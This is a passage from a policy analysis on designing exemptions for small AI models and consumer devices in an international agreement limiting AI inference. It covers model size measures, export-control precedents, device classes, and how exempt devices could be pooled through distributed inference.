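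A model does not have to fit in a computer's memory to run on it. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, describes software that runs a 1.5-terabyte model on a computer with 25 gigabytes of memory. Most of the weights must therefore stay on disk until the computer uses them, which makes the model slow. It would be too slow for a chatbot, but a person who wants one good answer to a dangerous question could leave the computer running overnight.

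### Computing used in training

An exemption that defined a small model by the training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose would cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-20b took 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP to train and that the original GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 38 times as much. Yet gpt-oss-20b scores 62 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 31 per cent. Training methods had improved in the meantime, and the newer model reasons before it answers.

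Distillation distorts this measure as well, because the computing used to train the large model is not counted in the small model's total. A regulator also couldn't determine the figure from the model file, and would have to rely on the developer's records or on outside estimates. Epoch AI labels its own estimates "speculative" even for models as prominent as GPT-5 and Grok 4.

### Tested capability

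Tests come closest to measuring what the parties fear, but a model's score depends on how long it may think. On the Progress Index, a newer scale from Artificial Analysis, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B scores 262 when it answers at once and 303 with the same weights at its highest reasoning effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)*. That 41-point difference is about as large as the gap between the best 7-billion-parameter model on that list and the best model of any size on it.

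Time limits can reverse a ranking of models on a phone. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence at pocket scale* (2026) reports tests of models small enough for 8 gigabytes of memory. Nanbeige4.2-3B ties for first place with 63 points when each answer may use up to 16,000 tokens. If each answer must finish within a minute on an iPhone 17 Pro, the model writes only about 850 tokens, seldom completes its reasoning, and scores 18. A regulator who tested it under realistic phone conditions would pass it easily, but an owner willing to wait could get the stronger performance.

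Tests also change. On 17 August 2026, Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the August release of DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53. Three weeks later Artificial Analysis introduced a new version of the index, on which the same model scored 36. An agreement that exempted models below 40 "on the index" would have exempted it as soon as the new version came out. The parties would need a fixed test of their own, and developers could then tune models to do well or badly on it. A test also cannot measure the effect of what users will add after release, such as further training or better tools.

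Capability is still the most relevant of the four criteria for an agreement about dangerous models, as long as the regulator tests models before release, at their highest reasoning effort, and for specific dangerous skills. Parameter count and memory work better as a first filter, so that the regulator doesn't have to test obviously weak models.

### How quickly frontier ability reaches one graphics card

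Any fixed size limit will exempt stronger models each year. Epoch AI measured the pace in *Frontier AI performance becomes accessible on consumer hardware within a year* (2025) by comparing the best open-weight models that fit on the top gaming card of the day (up to 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090) with the best models of any kind. It fitted a trend line to each group's scores over time and took the average distance between the lines as the lag.

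The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge and reasoning) and 6.3 on the Intelligence Index. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months. Epoch AI summarises this as 6 to 12 months. The Intelligence Index includes GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro, so the three shorter figures partly overlap, and the LM Arena figure deserves more weight than a simple average would give it. Developers of small models also tend to tune them for well-known tests, which makes the real lag longer than the measured one. But the study left out models that run partly from ordinary memory, and including them might shorten the lag a little.

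The study's data end in August 2025, but later results fit its findings. In April 2026 Artificial Analysis found that Qwen3.5 27B matched GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting and that Gemma 4 31B matched it at the low setting. GPT-5 had come out in August 2025, and Gemma 4 followed just under eight months later. The lag behind the frontier was somewhat longer, because neither comparison used GPT-5's highest reasoning setting. The two small models also did much worse on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, scoring −42 and −45 against GPT-5's −10. Artificial Analysis attributes this to their size, and longer reasoning does not fix it. This weakness may not offer much protection, because a user can give the model documents or a search tool.

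Epoch AI has also published a different, shorter lag. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) compares the best open-weight models of any size with the best closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. The average gap was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher than the closed one. Many of these open models do not fit on one device. Willison gives 753 billion parameters for GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open-weight model. At 4 bits, it would need about 400 gigabytes, the memory of thirteen RTX 5090s. The four-month figure is relevant to someone with a server, and the 6-to-12-month figure to someone with a gaming computer.

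General scores may hide differences between skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months for open-weight models of any size. No comparable figure exists for models that run on a single card, but their lag is presumably longer.

### What a phone, a laptop and a gaming card can run

The table shows the strongest small open-weight models in November 2026. The entry for the phone-sized K2 Horizon 3.7B comes from Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Tiny Open Source AI Models (≤4B)*, and the others come from its list of models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. The weights column uses Epoch AI's figure of 0.54 bytes per parameter. Compressed copies may score slightly lower than shown.

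| Device | Model | Parameters (active) | Weights at 4 bits | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | K2 Horizon 3.7B | 3.7 billion | 2 GB | 242 |
| High-end phone | K2 Horizon 7B | 7 billion | 4 GB | 263 |
| Laptop, for speed | K2 Horizon MoVA 36B | 36 billion (4 billion) | 19 GB | 281 |
| Laptop, for ability | Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | 303 |
| Gaming card, RTX 5090 | Nanbeige4.3-33B | 33 billion | 18 GB | 306 |

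Gemma 4 31B, which had matched GPT-5's low setting in April, scores 254 on this scale. By November, a model with less than a quarter of its parameters, small enough for a high-end phone, scored higher. A drafter can therefore no longer assume that phones run only weak models, although small models recall facts badly, so the phone is not a substitute for GPT-5 in every respect.

The two laptop rows show that a mixture of experts can generate text faster on the same machine. By the earlier formula for reading weights from memory, a laptop with a bandwidth of 256 gigabytes a second could generate at most about 17 tokens a second with Qwen3.8 27B. With K2 Horizon, which reads only 4 billion parameters per token, the limit is nearly 120. Some American developers now build models for such machines too. Dent (2026), in *Meta's 'open source' Muse Glimmer model can run on a single computer*, reports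 on a Meta model with 30 billion parameters that scores 267.

Artificial Analysis and Liquid AI, a company that makes small models, tested 41 compressed models on an iPhone 17 Pro in August 2026, and 33 of them ran. The two leaders were Liquid AI's own LFM2.5-2.6B and Nanbeige4.2-3B. LFM2.5-2.6B needed 2.3 gigabytes and took 8 seconds to read a prompt of about 800 words and write a 200-word reply, while Nanbeige4.2-3B needed 4 gigabytes and took 21 seconds. The speed results call for some caution because Liquid AI designed the speed test, although Artificial Analysis checked the method and measured the models' ability itself.

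Desktop computers can have far more memory than a gaming card. Meta built Muse Spark Open to run across two Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026) puts the cost of an alternative set of four smaller machines at about $38,000. Most households couldn't afford that, but a small company could, and none of the machines looks like a server.

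### Where a rule about models could take effect

An inspector cannot tell from outside which model a private computer is running. Stored at 4 bits per parameter, Qwen3.8 27B is a 15-gigabyte file, smaller than many video games, and it works without an internet connection. Regulators can therefore enforce a rule about model size only against those who make models, distribute them or build them into products.

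Developers are the most promising of these. The twelve highest entries on each of Artificial Analysis's two lists come from only eleven organisations, including Alibaba, Google, Meta, IBM and Nvidia. An agreement would need to include at least the United States and China, but regulators would not have to find thousands of companies. However, adapting an existing model takes far fewer resources than building one. Epoch AI lists s1-32B, an adapted model that researchers at two American universities and two other organisations produced in January 2025. It scored almost 60 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, close to DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. Limits on developers could therefore be more reliable at stopping new models from large companies than at stopping improvements to existing ones.

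Download sites could also enforce a rule by refusing models above a certain size. Engadget names Hugging Face, the best-known of these sites, as the source for Muse Spark Open, and Inkling 2 Mini is available there too. Comparing uploads with a list of forbidden files would not be enough, because outsiders publish their own compressed versions and compression changes the whole file. A site would have to read each file's structure and count the model's parameters. Even then, users could exchange copies over file-sharing networks or on memory sticks.

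App stores have some control over what software runs on phones, especially iPhones, whose owners get most of their software from Apple's store. But an app can download a model after it is installed, so the store would have to forbid such downloads or check them. Windows and Linux users can install software from anywhere.

Device makers have a different kind of influence because they choose the model that comes with the product. According to Google's *Gemma 4* announcement, the company developed its two smallest Gemma 4 models with its Pixel phone team and the chip companies Qualcomm and MediaTek. It offers them to Android developers through AICore, the part of the operating system that runs models for apps. A few companies can therefore decide which models hundreds of millions of phones run by default.

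### Models that people already have

The main objection to all these controls is that they come too late for existing models. People have already downloaded the models in the table, so exempting only models weaker than Qwen3.8 27B would make its current users offenders whom nobody could detect. In practice, a size rule must therefore allow models at least as strong as the strongest already released.

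Controls on new releases could slow the rise of that minimum. If the lag that Epoch AI measured persists, a gaming card bought today will run models roughly comparable to the current frontier within about a year, but only if developers keep publishing weights. If they stopped, owners would have to rely on longer reasoning, further training and better hardware. Better hardware alone could help, since the weights of Muse Spark Open are already public and home computers with enough memory to run it will become cheaper. A drafter should therefore judge a size rule by the largest models already released, not just those that fit on today's devices.

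A size limit is easier to enforce on models that companies ship inside products. A maker of phones, cars or robots installs the same model in every unit of a product line, so an inspector can buy one unit and examine it, or require the company to hand over the file. A company that lies also risks losing sales. Memory is a workable measure of size here because the manufacturer has fixed both the precision of the weights and the hardware that runs them. The rule would have to cover software updates, or a company could sell a car with a small model and replace it with a larger one a month later.

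Owners could still install other software on devices that permit it, and a rule for manufacturers would not stop a determined person with a gaming computer. But most people keep the software that comes with a product, so the rule would govern much of what exempt devices do in ordinary use.

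## Exempting by kind of device and use

An agreement could also exempt whole kinds of product, such as phones or the computers inside cars, and apply a performance threshold to everything else. Drafters could then consider what people buy a machine for, which performance figures don't show. For instance, any single set of performance limits loose enough to exempt gaming computers, laptops and cars would also exempt Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000.

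Chip companies want rules to distinguish between kinds of device and use. The trade association of American chip makers complained that the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the US government has since withdrawn, applied to data-centre and consumer products alike, "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). Its members had sales to lose, but the same complaint could be made about any rule based only on performance.

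The drafter then has to define "phone" and "car". The definitions can be based on the product's physical form, what its maker designed and marketed it for, or what its owner does with it.

### Form, purpose and use

Physical form is the easiest criterion to check. If an exemption covers any computer fixed inside a road vehicle, an inspector can buy one car of each model, take it apart, and see how the computer is attached and whether it starts without the rest of the car. This check doesn't rely on anyone's honesty, so a company can cheat only by changing the product itself, which costs money but is possible. A van with a rack of H100s bolted to its floor would meet this definition, so the definition needs a second condition, such as that the vehicle could not drive as sold without the computer.

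Evidence of a maker's purpose comes from design files, advertisements, price lists and sales records. Advertisements are the weakest evidence, because a company can relabel a product by rewriting the brochure. Sales records are better because they show who buys the product. If hosting companies buy a third of the units of a "gaming" card, its label is little evidence of its purpose. Some physical features also reveal a purpose. For example, a card without its own fans relies on a server's strong airflow and would overheat in most home computers.

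How a device is used is closest to what an agreement is meant to control, but it is also the hardest thing to verify. An inspector must know what software the machine is running and for whom, and a single visit is weak evidence because the same computer can steer a robot in the morning and run a chatbot in the afternoon. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need ongoing physical access to chips just to tell training from inference. Telling one kind of inference from another is harder still. A company can also easily disguise a use by putting a general-purpose model inside a product with a narrow name, such as a "navigation assistant" that also writes computer code.

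### The American "designed or marketed" test

The American chip rules relied on numerical thresholds alone until October 2023, when the Bureau of Industry and Security added the note that exempts chips below 4,800 TPP if they are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters". A chip designed for games loses the exemption if its maker advertises it to data centres.

Whether a chip is sold for data centres affects its licensing only within a certain range of performance. For example, a chip with 3,000 TPP on 400 square millimetres of silicon has a performance density of 7.5. The limit for data-centre chips that dense is 1,600 TPP, so the chip needs a licence for some destinations if it is sold for data centres, but not if it is sold for gaming computers. Above 4,800 TPP, the rule controls chips sold for either use. Relabelling a chip can therefore at most triple its permitted arithmetic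 speed. This ceiling is the best feature of the test, and an exemption for phones or cars should have one too.

Above the ceiling, a chip's purpose still affects the paperwork. Mondaq's *China Semiconductor Export Regulations, Episode V* (2024) describes a revision that split the lighter procedure for such chips in two from April 2024. Exporters to China and other countries under American arms embargoes must notify the agency and wait 25 days, while exporters to a further group of countries need not give notice. Both versions require a written purchase order. The article describes the eligible chips as those "not used in data centers", but how a chip is used is a different test from what it was designed and marketed for. A maker can know a chip's design and marketing at the time of sale, but not where the chip will be in three years. If an inference agreement confused the two tests in the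 same way, owners could lose an exemption that the maker had promised them, or makers could become liable for what strangers do.

The draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It* also relies on purpose, but on the purpose a chip was designed for, wherever the buyer installs it. It defines AI chips as specialised chips "designed primarily for AI computations" and lists NPUs (neural processing units, the circuits that speed up AI in phones and laptops) among the examples. In a phone, however, the NPU is usually one part of a larger chip that also runs the apps and the camera. Nearly every recent phone therefore contains an AI chip if the definition applies to the NPU alone, but most phones contain none if it applies to the whole chip.

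The draft adds that AI chips may include hardware that its makers did not intend for AI but that others can effectively repurpose. This does little harm in a treaty that regulates only clusters above 16 H100-equivalents. But it would undo the definition in an exemption for small devices, because people can repurpose any gaming card, and many already do. The draft leaves the precise terms to an annex, and for an inference limit, writing that annex would be most of the work.

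### Exemptions for particular uses

The closest precedent for an exemption by use is in the November 2026 US rule on remote access to chips. It requires a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries, but not if the computing is only for a "commercial recommender system". Online shops and social media companies use such systems to choose which products or videos to show each person. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the definition, which requires the system to be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. The exporter must also report the arrangement to the agency.

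Lawyers already describe the boundary differently. WilmerHale says the definition excludes any system designed or used to generate new content. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) describes it more strictly, as excluding systems that incorporate generative models. A shop that uses a language model to read product descriptions but shows customers only a ranked list probably qualifies under WilmerHale's description, but not under the stricter one. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) describes recommenders as systems that companies use "primarily" to filter and suggest, which is much looser than "exclusively". Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) calls the exclusion narrow and notes that other licensing requirements may still apply.

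Whichever account is right, the rule needs some exclusion of generative systems. A language model writes by ranking every token in its vocabulary, choosing one of the most likely, and repeating the process, so a creative lawyer could argue that it is a system for suggesting content. The distinction between recommenders and language models is also becoming less clear because some newer recommenders predict a customer's next purchase in much the same way as a language model predicts the next word.

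The same wording would fail for speech recognition. Many speech recognisers generate text token by token from a recording, so a ban on generating new content would cover an ordinary dictation app. A better definition would require the output to be a transcript or translation of what someone said. An inspector could then test a product by asking it a question aloud, which a transcriber would write down rather than answer. The test is crude, since a company could hide an assistant behind a password, but it would catch general models that are simply sold as transcribers.

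Driving is easier to define, because a driving system's output goes to the steering, brakes and motor. Scher and colleagues allow an exemption for self-driving cars and other AI built for a single application. Their agreement doesn't control inference, so the exemption helps companies that develop driving systems but doesn't affect car owners. The same exemption from a limit on inference would be much harder to police, because trained driving systems run in millions of cars, whereas the few developers that train them work at large sites that inspectors can visit.

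A recommender system runs on the same chips as a chatbot, and an operator could switch from one to the other in an afternoon. An exemption by use must therefore end when the use changes. According to WilmerHale, the agency treats a change to a prohibited use as a new transfer that needs authorisation, even if the hardware stays where it is. An inference agreement could adopt this principle, but someone would still have to detect the change. Exemptions by use are therefore better suited to large sites than to household devices, because an operator of a large site can keep records and receive inspectors.

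### Phones, vehicles and robots

The answers to three practical questions largely determine how easily someone could turn an exempt device to other work.

| Device | Does the computer work outside the product? | When is it idle? | Who can change its software remotely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Seldom, but a whole phone works as a small computer while plugged in | At night, and after the owner buys a new one | Makers of the phone and its operating system; app developers |
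| Vehicle | Yes, with suitable power, cooling and unlocked software | Whenever the car is parked | The car maker |
| Robot | Yes; shops sell the same modules separately | While charging or between shifts | The robot's maker, or the company that runs the fleet |
| Personal computer | A graphics card works in any compatible machine | Most of the day | Makers of the operating system and other software; an employer's IT department |
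| Small server | It is already complete and needs only power and a network | Often at night and at weekends | Whoever has the administrator's password |

A phone's AI circuits sharpen photographs, recognise faces and speech, translate, and sometimes run a small language model. Phones are the easiest class to exempt because they can be defined well by their form, as hand-held devices with their own screen, battery and mobile connection. Dealers already sell metal boxes that hold twenty or so phone circuit boards without screens or batteries, mainly to people who fake clicks and app reviews. A definition that mentioned only phone processors would exempt those boxes.

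The owner of a phone has less control over it than the definition suggests, because Apple, Google or another phone maker could give millions of phones new tasks with one update. The exemption could therefore be limited to computing that a phone does for its user, so that companies could not benefit from it when they use their customers' phones for their own purposes.

In a car, the AI computer turns camera and radar signals into a picture of the road, predicts what other drivers will do, and brakes or steers. Safety is the main argument for an exemption, since a car that reached an inference limit while moving could crash. Regulators could also build on existing rules. UN Regulation 156, which the European Union and Japan apply among others, requires car makers to maintain an approved system for managing software updates. Officials could add the AI computer to the file they already keep on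 each model. In the United States, where makers certify their own cars, no such file exists.

A car's computer can work on a bench if someone supplies the right power and cooling and gets past the maker's software locks. Few people would bother, because Nvidia sells developers the same processor in a desktop kit. The exemption should therefore apply to the installed computer, not the model of chip, or the kits would be exempt too. The greater risk is again that the maker could use the cars it has sold for outside computing. It already has the access it would need, because it can update every car, and most private cars are parked for more than twenty hours a day.

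The case for exempting robots is similar to the case for cars, but robots are harder to define. Their computers interpret images, plan movements and, in newer machines, run models that turn spoken instructions into actions. A robot that has to wait for permission to compute may drop what it is carrying. Robots have no common system of approval, as cars do, and no agreed shape. The term covers both a robotic vacuum cleaner and a mechanical arm bolted to a cabinet full of processors.

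The computer is also easier to separate from the robot. Nvidia's robot computer, the Jetson AGX Thor, comes as a module with ordinary Linux software, so a buyer can run a chatbot on it as soon as it arrives, without building a robot. An exemption for robots should therefore apply only once a maker has installed the module in a finished machine that moves, and should allow only as much computing as the machine needs. Laboratories and small workshops that build their own robots would then have to rely on the general performance threshold, which a single module would probably meet.

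### Personal computers and small servers

Personal computers are the class of device that regulation would harm most, and the hardest to distinguish from others. Their AI circuits blur the background of video calls, improve the graphics of games and run language models, but a computer's purpose depends on the software its owner installs. A rule that covered ordinary laptops would burden almost every office and many homes. Laptops are easy to recognise by their form, but a desktop computer may be indistinguishable from a small server, even when an inspector opens it.

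The number of users is a weak basis for exempting personal computers, even though people think of them as machines for one person. Free software lets any desktop answer requests over a network, so the number of users can change in minutes. Machines with one user each can also belong to the same owner. A company with 50,000 laptops, for example, can usually install software on all of them at once through its IT department.

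The definitions classify Nvidia's DGX Spark differently. It is about the size of a thick paperback and plugs into an ordinary socket, and Nvidia sells it as a personal AI supercomputer. By form it is a personal computer. Under the American test it would probably also count as a consumer product, because its chip is below 4,800 TPP and Nvidia markets it for desks. Under the treaty draft's definition it is clearly AI hardware. It also has a network port rated at 200 gigabits a second, which lets owners join two machines to run a larger model and which few people need at home for anything else.

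Port speed may be a better criterion than the product's name. The treaty draft treats machines as a networked cluster if the connections between them exceed 25 gigabits a second in total. An exemption for personal computers could require slower ports than that, which would exclude the Spark as now sold but still cover most laptops and gaming computers. It would also exclude recent Apple computers with Thunderbolt 5 ports, which run at 80 gigabits a second and are mainly for screens and disks, though people also use them to link Macs for AI. The criterion works only for products as sold, because the owner of a desktop with a free slot can add a fast network card for a few hundred dollars.

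Gaming cards present the opposite difficulty, because they are consumer products that end up in servers. The RTX 5090's large fans and high power draw make it awkward to pack eight into one machine. Yet hosting companies rent out gaming cards by the hour, and workshops in China have rebuilt RTX 4090s with slimmer coolers to fit them into servers, sometimes doubling the memory as well. In 2017 Nvidia tried to keep the two markets separate by changing the licence for its gaming-card software to forbid use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. This gave large, law-abiding companies a reason to buy the more expensive data-centre cards, but others kept using gaming cards.

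The word "designed" does little to separate gaming products from data-centre products, because Nvidia uses the same silicon design, with different parts enabled, in the RTX 5090, in the RTX PRO 6000 for workstations and in a version of the PRO 6000 for servers. A rule about chips would have to classify that design as either gaming or data-centre, and would be wrong for some of the cards. The definition should instead apply to the finished product, since the cards differ in memory, cooling and price. It should also specify whose marketing counts, because a dealer can advertise a gaming card for servers without the maker's consent.

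Numerical ceilings work better when each class of device has its own, because limits meant for laptops and cars then no longer exempt the PRO 6000. A separate limit of, say, 40 gigabytes of memory for graphics cards would exempt the RTX 5090 (32 gigabytes) but not the PRO 6000 (96 gigabytes). Laptops could still be allowed 128 gigabytes, but with a much lower limit on bandwidth.

The case for exempting small servers as a class is weak. Clinics use them to analyse X-rays, shops to detect theft and law firms to search confidential files. These owners have good reasons not to send their data to an outside company, and little time for paperwork. But a small server's form does not limit what it can do. An eight-chip machine fits in the same cabinet as a weak one, and both can answer strangers' requests all night. Most servers also contain a second, tiny computer that lets an administrator restart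 the machine or reinstall its software remotely, even when it is switched off, so the person in control may be in another country.

The general performance threshold would exempt the weakest servers in clinics and law firms. For stronger servers, the agreement could offer a registered exemption by use, under which the owner declares one application and accepts an occasional check. A clinic's X-ray software changes rarely and comes from a few suppliers, so an inspector could compare it with the supplier's copy. This would burden the server's owner more than a phone owner, but the server can do far more than a phone.

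### A list of products or a general definition

An agreement can define exempt classes in general terms and let makers judge whether their products qualify, or it can publish a list of approved products. A general definition covers a new phone on the day it goes on sale, treats small and large makers alike, and gives no official the power to delay a competitor's product. But makers interpret it in their own favour, and an inspector who disagrees has to argue about the product's purpose and design.

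A list of exempt products establishes in advance which devices qualify. A customs officer or inspector only needs to check a model number, and the body that approves products can consider features that are hard to put into a formula, such as whether owners can replace the software. But adding products to a list is slow, and the approving body may come under pressure to favour domestic companies. An entry can also become wrong even if the hardware stays the same, for instance if an update unlocks a car's computer. Approval should therefore cover the maker's control of the software as well as the machine, and lapse if that control ends.

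The length of the list depends on the class of device. Companies release hundreds of phone models a year, but fewer than ten companies design most of their processors, so a rule could define a phone and include a short list of phone processors. Car makers already submit each model for approval in much of the world. Personal computers are the hardest to list, because shops and hobbyists assemble them from parts in so many combinations. A list could cover graphics cards and complete AI desktops, but not every computer.

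The United States has moved towards combining the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security revised its rules for chip factories in January 2025 after companies asked for additional procedures for checking their customers, which suggests the general definitions had left them unsure. Under the November 2026 rule, factories need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless an "approved" or an "authorized" company designed them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that designers can be authorized only if they are headquartered in certain countries or Taiwan, while the agency grants approved status to particular companies. Israel is not among those countries, so Israeli designers without approved status face immediate disruption. With the general category, the agency does not have to examine every company, and it can use the list to approve legitimate companies that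 the category leaves out.

For small devices, the greater risk is that the definition will exempt a product nobody foresaw. The agreement could exempt phones, ordinary cars and laptops by definition, and require makers of desktop AI computers, robot modules and powerful graphics cards to apply to have them listed as exempt. It would also need a way to deny the exemption to specific products that meet the definition. WilmerHale reports that the November rule gives the agency a similar power, which lets it notify companies individually that specified items need a licence.

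Withdrawing an exemption is easy for products still in the factory but nearly impossible for those already in people's homes. If a popular gaming card lost its exemption, hundreds of thousands of owners would have to register or stop using it, and most would probably do neither. A withdrawal should therefore apply only to new sales and to anyone who holds many of the cards. Because it would not cover most cards already sold, the approving body has to examine doubtful products before they go on sale.

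## How exempt devices can be pooled

Exemptions apply to devices individually, but an operator who controls thousands of exempt devices can use them together. How much the operator gains depends mostly on what the devices must send one another while they work, which differs greatly between four arrangements.

| Arrangement | What travels over the network | What limits speed | Suitable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
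| Scattered devices, each with a whole model | Prompts and answers | Speed and memory of each device | Large numbers of independent requests |
| One model split across scattered devices | Intermediate results, for every token | Network delay | Bulk work that nobody is waiting for |
| Many devices in one building | Either of the above, over fast local cables | Power, heat and the devices themselves | Almost any inference, including large models |
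| A fleet that a maker has sold | Prompts and answers, and the model in a software update | Idle hours, electricity and owners' consent | Independent requests to a model that fits the device |

### Separate requests on scattered devices

When every device holds its own copy of the model, the operator sends each one a prompt and collects the answer. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which describes a system for running models on scattered gaming graphics cards, explains that copies serving different requests exchange no data while they work.

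The traffic is only text, so it needs very little bandwidth. A token is about four bytes, so a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500 come to 6 kilobytes. An RTX 5090 running an 8-billion-parameter model for as many people as its memory allows generates at most about 3,100 tokens a second. A thousand of these cards would generate 3.1 million tokens, or about 12 megabytes, a second, which is roughly what a single 100-megabit broadband line can carry.

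Network delay hardly matters. If a message takes 50 milliseconds each way, a reply of any length arrives a tenth of a second later. The largest transfer is the model, which each device downloads once. A 15-gigabyte model takes 20 minutes to download at 100 megabits a second.

A cap on connection speed is therefore a weak defence against this kind of pooling. Scher and Thiergart propose slow outside links to block training, using the example of a group of 128 chips. If those chips were H100s running the same small model at full load, they would generate about 26 megabits of text a second. A cap would have to be lower than the speed of many home connections to limit that output.

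Scientists have pooled computers in this way for decades. Folding@home, which began in 2000, simulates how proteins move. According to *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets*, even a small protein could take thousands of years to simulate on one computer, so researchers divided the problem into "work units" that run independently on volunteers' machines. In 2020, while studying the coronavirus, the project reached exascale, or 10¹⁸ operations a second. Counted as 32-bit arithmetic, that is 32 million TPP, or about as much as 2,000 H100s. The comparison is loose because protein simulations make little use of the circuits that give modern chips most of their speed at AI.

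Folding@home's researchers had to invent a way to divide their problem, but many AI tasks already consist of separate requests. An operator might want a million different messages, a summary of every document in an archive, or ten thousand attempts at the same puzzle. AI agents working on the same project can also run on separate devices, because they coordinate by exchanging text. If a device fails, the operator loses one answer and sends the request to another machine.

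Pooling devices this way has two firm limits. A single conversation runs no faster on a thousand cards than on one, because each token depends on those before it. The pool also cannot run a model that is too large for each device's memory, so a million phones can run many copies of a model that fits on one phone, but not a larger model.

If a pool uses other people's devices, their owners may also be able to read the prompts, and a careless or hostile owner could return false answers. An operator can check for false answers by sending each request to two machines and comparing the results, but that halves the pool's capacity.

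### One model split across scattered devices

A model too large for any one device can still run on several. Language models consist of layers, which process each token in order, so each device can hold a few consecutive layers and pass its intermediate results to the next device. Engineers call this pipeline parallelism. When the last device has produced a token, the token goes back to the start and the process begins again. For one conversation:

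**time per token = total computing time + network trips × (delay per trip + data per trip ÷ connection speed)**

Pooled devices exchange little data. *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet* (Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues, 2023) reports that for a model the size of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the intermediate results for one token take up about 25 kilobytes. Sending them at 100 megabits a second takes 2 milliseconds, while the delay between distant homes may be 50 milliseconds. With ten devices, each token makes ten trips and spends about 520 milliseconds on the network. The pool therefore writes fewer than two tokens a second, however fast its chips are.

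Borzunov and colleagues tested this with Petals, their system for running large models on volunteers' graphics cards. Much smaller models have since overtaken the ones they used, but network delay has the same effect today. They first ran Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, on three servers. The system wrote 2.29 tokens a second whether the connection speed was 1 gigabit or 100 megabits a second. When they also raised the round-trip delay from under 5 milliseconds to 100, the speed fell to 1.57 tokens a second. Each token took 0.2 seconds longer, as the formula predicts for four one-way trips of 50 milliseconds, from the user to the first server, on to the second and third, and back to the user.

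In another test, BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, wrote 0.83 tokens a second when split across 14 servers in Europe and North America. That is slow, but a single machine that kept the model in ordinary memory and loaded each layer when needed could have managed 0.18 at best. The same 14 servers processed 179 tokens a second when they read large batches of existing text, because they did not have to finish one token before starting the next.

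Splitting a model across devices also makes it more vulnerable to failures. If ten devices are each independently available 95 per cent of the time, all ten are available at once only about 60 per cent of the time. In a test with a smaller model, Borzunov and colleagues gave every transfer between devices a 1 per cent chance of failing. Software that started again after each failure slowed to 0.18 tokens a second, from 17.1 without failures. Petals, which keeps a copy of the intermediate results on the user's computer so that a replacement device can catch up, slowed from 11.4 to 3.4.

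Newer systems raise total output by handling many conversations together. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2026) present BloomBee, an extension of Petals, in *Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization*. They split a 30-billion-parameter Llama model across three RTX 5090s and ran 32 conversations at once. Each transfer then carried 416 kilobytes, enough for connection speed to matter. Communication took 17.8 per cent of the time on a data-centre network and 56.6 per cent when the machines were in three American states.

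BloomBee reduces the loss by compressing the data and by dividing the conversations into groups, so that a card can work on one group while another group's data is travelling. With connections of 20 megabits a second, the low end of Chen and colleagues' range for home users, the three cards generated 67 tokens a second, 1.76 times as many as with Petals. That is only about two tokens a second for each of the 32 conversations, so the researchers recommend the system for offline work such as processing large sets of documents.

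A single RTX 5090 might do better than these three. Compressing the same model to 4 bits per parameter loses some quality but shrinks it to about 18 gigabytes, which fits in the card's memory. The card could then generate up to 100 tokens a second for one user, according to the bandwidth formula. Splitting a model across devices is worth considering only if it is still too large for one card after compression.

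The tests in *Parallax* lead to a similar conclusion. Tong and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on five RTX 5090s and two RTX 4090s in separate data centres, with an average delay of 10 milliseconds. In its best result, the system completed 3.6 times as many requests as a rival system, but the seven cards together still finished only one request every two and a half seconds. At 16 bits per parameter, each copy of the model needed at least three cards, so the pool could hold only two. At 4 bits, each card could have held its own copy. The system is already designed to make as many copies as possible and divide each into as few pieces as possible, because each extra piece adds more communication time than it saves in computing time.

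Speculative decoding reduces the number of network trips. A small model on the user's computer guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, but each trip must carry data for every guess. With 32 conversations, Chen and colleagues found the technique worthwhile on a 45-gigabit data-centre network but not at 500 megabits or less. By their formula, the connection speed needed to break even rises in proportion to the number of conversations, so a pool that serves one person might still benefit.

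### Many devices in one building

Inside a building, a message between devices takes well under a millisecond, so an operator can run separate copies of a model or split a large one across them, as the task requires. Even cheap networking is adequate. Borzunov and colleagues ran BLOOM on three data-centre chips in separate machines with 1-gigabit connections and got 1.71 tokens a second, about 30 per cent less than the 2.46 they got when the three chips shared one server.

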